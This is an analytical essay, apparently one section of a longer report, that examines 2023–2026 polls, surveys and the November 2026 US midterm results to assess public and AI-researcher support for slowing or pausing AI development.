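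Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a small risk of extinction justifies spending much more on safety research. A person could accept all their numbers and prefer this spending to a slowdown.

### What the public supports

More Americans want to slow AI down than to stop it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 47% said AI companies should slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a poll from the same month, found the same preference.

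Safety rules are more popular than a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it, while 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. So some people who don't want a slowdown for its own sake would accept one as a side effect of safety rules.

A stricter proposal also has majority support. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. The polling firm Data for Progress described the bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The poll came out the day after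 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning can't explain much of the result. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a voter who liked only the pause might still have supported the bill.

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | A pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% |
| Data for Progress, US, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
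| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Slowing down, or stopping until safety can be evaluated | 77% | At most 23% |
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
| Politico/Public First, six countries, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, instead of continuing for "significant benefits" | 45–51% | 31–40% |

### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

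Support looks weaker when people have to choose between safety and benefits. In a mid-September poll for Politico, Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries whether AI was already good enough and development should pause, or whether it should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause reached 51% only in Britain and was 45% in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. These figures don't support the article's claim that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause.

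The lost benefits may not fully explain the gap between these figures and Quinnipiac's 77%. Quinnipiac let people choose slowing down, which suits someone who wants both new medicines and more caution, while Politico offered only a full pause or carrying on.

Just mentioning that some people disagree seems to matter less. In 2023 YouGov asked about a pause in three different ways and found support between 58% and 61%, with 60% for the wording that included a short statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities then found only 51% support with a question that gave the views of technology leaders on both sides, but 20% of its respondents chose a neutral answer. Among people who took a side, about 67% supported a pause in its survey, compared with about 74% in YouGov's version with the opposing view, so neutral answers don't account for much of the difference. The pollsters also used different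 samples, and either sample could have been slightly unrepresentative.

When Politico's pollsters asked separately about international competition, majorities in several countries accepted falling behind others in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. Americans who voted for Donald Trump were more divided. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that they favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, and that nearly half said the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead means taking risks. In Europe and Canada, by contrast, concern about the pace largely crossed party lines, according to Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026).

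Americans would give up a lead by agreeing to fall behind in AI, while Spaniards would give up little, because Spain has none of the leading AI companies. Comparing different polls can't show how much the mention of China matters. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask half the sample about a pause and the other half about a pause that China might not join.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences more carefully with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might have to choose between a national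 law that favours innovation and an international industry code that favours safety. The features were combined at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of each one.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. This gap of 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It was widest in the UK, Germany and the US. People in China also chose safety-first proposals more often, but the gap there was small enough to be chance.

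People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the US, where there was no clear preference, and China, where people preferred national rules. This is awkward for supporters of a worldwide slowdown, which would most need the agreement of these two countries.

The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and included no proposal to pause AI development. Many respondents may have taken "safety" to mean accurate police software rather than the survival of humanity. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high incomes, a university education and professional or managerial jobs. Politicians and their advisers mostly come from this group, so they may be less cautious than the public.

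### What AI researchers prefer

AI researchers are much more divided about pace than the public is. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% of those who answered chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%.

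In the same survey, 51% put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Since 63% wanted the current pace or a faster one, at least 14% must have seen that much risk without wanting a slowdown, provided that similar people answered both questions. Some may think that progress makes AI safer, or that only careless developers would carry on during a slowdown. Others may give the benefits more weight than the risk.

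The researchers agree more about safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it. A researcher can support more safety research without deciding whether China would honour an agreement and without giving up her next project.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This may be the October survey by Cybernews in which, according to Playtech, almost 40% of 103 researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems. The figures would be consistent if about another 10% wanted to stop development.

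The two surveys don't establish that support among researchers has risen from 34% to over half since 2024. One of them had only 103 respondents, so chance alone could move its result by about ten points in either direction. They also recruited people differently, and ESPAI asked which pace would make people optimistic, which is a milder question than whether companies should slow down or stop. Researchers may well have become more cautious after the events of 2026, but these surveys can't show by how much.

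People can want a slowdown without being pessimistic about AI in general. In the Cybernews survey, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. At least 12% must have held both views.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the survey of more than 270 AI risk experts mentioned earlier, held in three rounds in late 2025. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This weighs against leaving safety to customers, though it doesn't show support for a slowdown.

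### Whether fear of extinction drives support

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of 2,444 Americans, people were more likely to support a pause if they expected AI to do more harm than good, worried about it in daily life, or thought it likely to cause extinction within 50 years. People who expected harm were also more likely to support a federal agency to regulate AI, but the link between support for the agency and belief in extinction was too weak to rely on.

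Most supporters of a pause didn't think extinction likely, though. In that survey, 51% wanted a pause, while only 22% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Even if all of that 22% supported both a pause and federal regulation, they would make up less than half of those who supported a pause and less than a third of the 70% who supported regulation.

The oldest respondents were the most likely to support a pause, although belief that AI would cause human extinction fell with age. Women were also more supportive than men, despite being more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Something other than fear of superintelligence must explain these differences. For example, a retired teacher might want a pause because she hates automated phone lines and worries about her grandchildren's jobs.

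People seem to support regulation because they think AI is dangerous, and not mainly because they distrust AI companies or belong to the left. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But when Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who were alike in age, education, income, occupation, politics and trust in government, those who saw AI as risky supported regulation more, while those who distrusted technology firms didn't. Political ideology made no clear difference either.

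Lundgren and Tallberg's measure of risk was general, however, and could include lost jobs, surveillance and deepfakes as well as extinction. Support for regulation hardly differed by occupation, but that doesn't rule out fears about jobs, because people in secure jobs can worry about their children's prospects. They also asked about regulation in general, which is much less demanding than a pause.

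No published survey seems to have compared people's support for a pause with their views on extinction and jobs, their trust and their party. Such a survey would still leave some doubt about cause and effect, because people who already want to stop AI may say that it will kill everyone in order to sound convincing. An experiment could change one belief at a time. Menon and Zhang's experiment, described earlier, did this by telling people that transformative AI was close, which barely changed their support for retraining or a basic income. A similar experiment testing whether extinction warnings change support for a pause would be more informative.

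The available evidence suggests that fear of extinction increases support for slowing AI, but that support would still be large without this fear. A politician could win majority support for AI regulation without persuading voters that humanity might die out.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the US midterm elections on 3 November, and many of their candidates had campaigned against AI companies and data centres. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) called the result a revolt against data centres, which many people fear will use up water and energy, and did not mention extinction.

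Some winners did campaign on the dangers of AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, has called for a "full-on pause" in developing the most advanced AI because he thinks it is advancing faster than safety work. Annie Andrews, elected to the Senate from South Carolina, proposed a two-year ban on new data centres, but her reason was that rich companies were "steamrollering" communities, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks drop sharply as Democrats win raises fears about AI investment* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in Texas, promised to temporarily halt approvals of new data centres.

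We can't tell from these victories how many votes candidates gained by campaigning on AI. Democrats did well across the country, and no published exit poll appears to have included a question on whether AI affected people's choices. El-Sayed might have won by the same margin without mentioning AI. A fairer test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with other Democrats in similar seats.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence, because each concerns one subject. The election website Ballotpedia counted 41 ballot measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to Head Topics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off*. Fear of extinction could have led some voters to support these measures, but ballots don't record people's reasons. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to nearby data centres jumped without a similar change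 in views of AI, which points towards local concerns.

Investors expected the elections to matter. On 5 November American shares lost about $3.2 trillion, and Nvidia, which makes many of the chips used for AI, fell by more than 9%. High share prices, rising interest rates and poor results at another chipmaker, Qualcomm, probably made the fall worse.

The fall may also test how firm public support is. Many Americans own AI shares through their workplace pensions, so anyone who checked their account that week saw what a slowdown might cost them. Every poll in this section predates the fall. If Quinnipiac repeated its question about independent standards and still found 86% support, we would have better evidence that people who say they would accept slower development mean it.

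### From votes to laws

Even after an election win, a law that slows AI faces obstacles. Democrats will control the new Congress, and the Sanders and Casar bill may be popular, but President Trump opposes a slowdown and can veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In Texas, Hinojosa will have a Democratic House but a Republican Senate.

Politicians also have less to gain from popular AI policies than the polls suggest. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Out of 1,000 voters, about 680 might support the bill and 250 oppose it, but only 60 would rank AI that high. If those 60 split the same way and voted on AI alone, a candidate who supported the bill would gain 41 votes and lose 15. That could decide a close race, but many of those 41 people would probably have voted for the same party anyway. A voter who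 wants action on AI also may not know who to vote for, since 49% of Americans trust neither party on it.

Governments can also act without waiting for voters. Earlier in 2026 the US government cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until the government reversed the orders. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, responded to warnings from AI developers by inviting the leading companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace of AI development. She was reacting to experts' fears at least as much as to the public's, but her response has not yet led to a law.

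The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy specialists about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected different countries and bodies to govern AI in a fragmented way, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep up with the technology.

Even a law that passes may not reduce the danger people fear. A halt to new data centres would save local water and electricity, but it would slow the training of advanced AI only if companies couldn't build elsewhere or use their existing computers more efficiently. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the US is expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). That equals less than four months of building at the expected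 rate. Some projects would move to more permissive states, and others might go abroad, where American safety rules would be harder to enforce.
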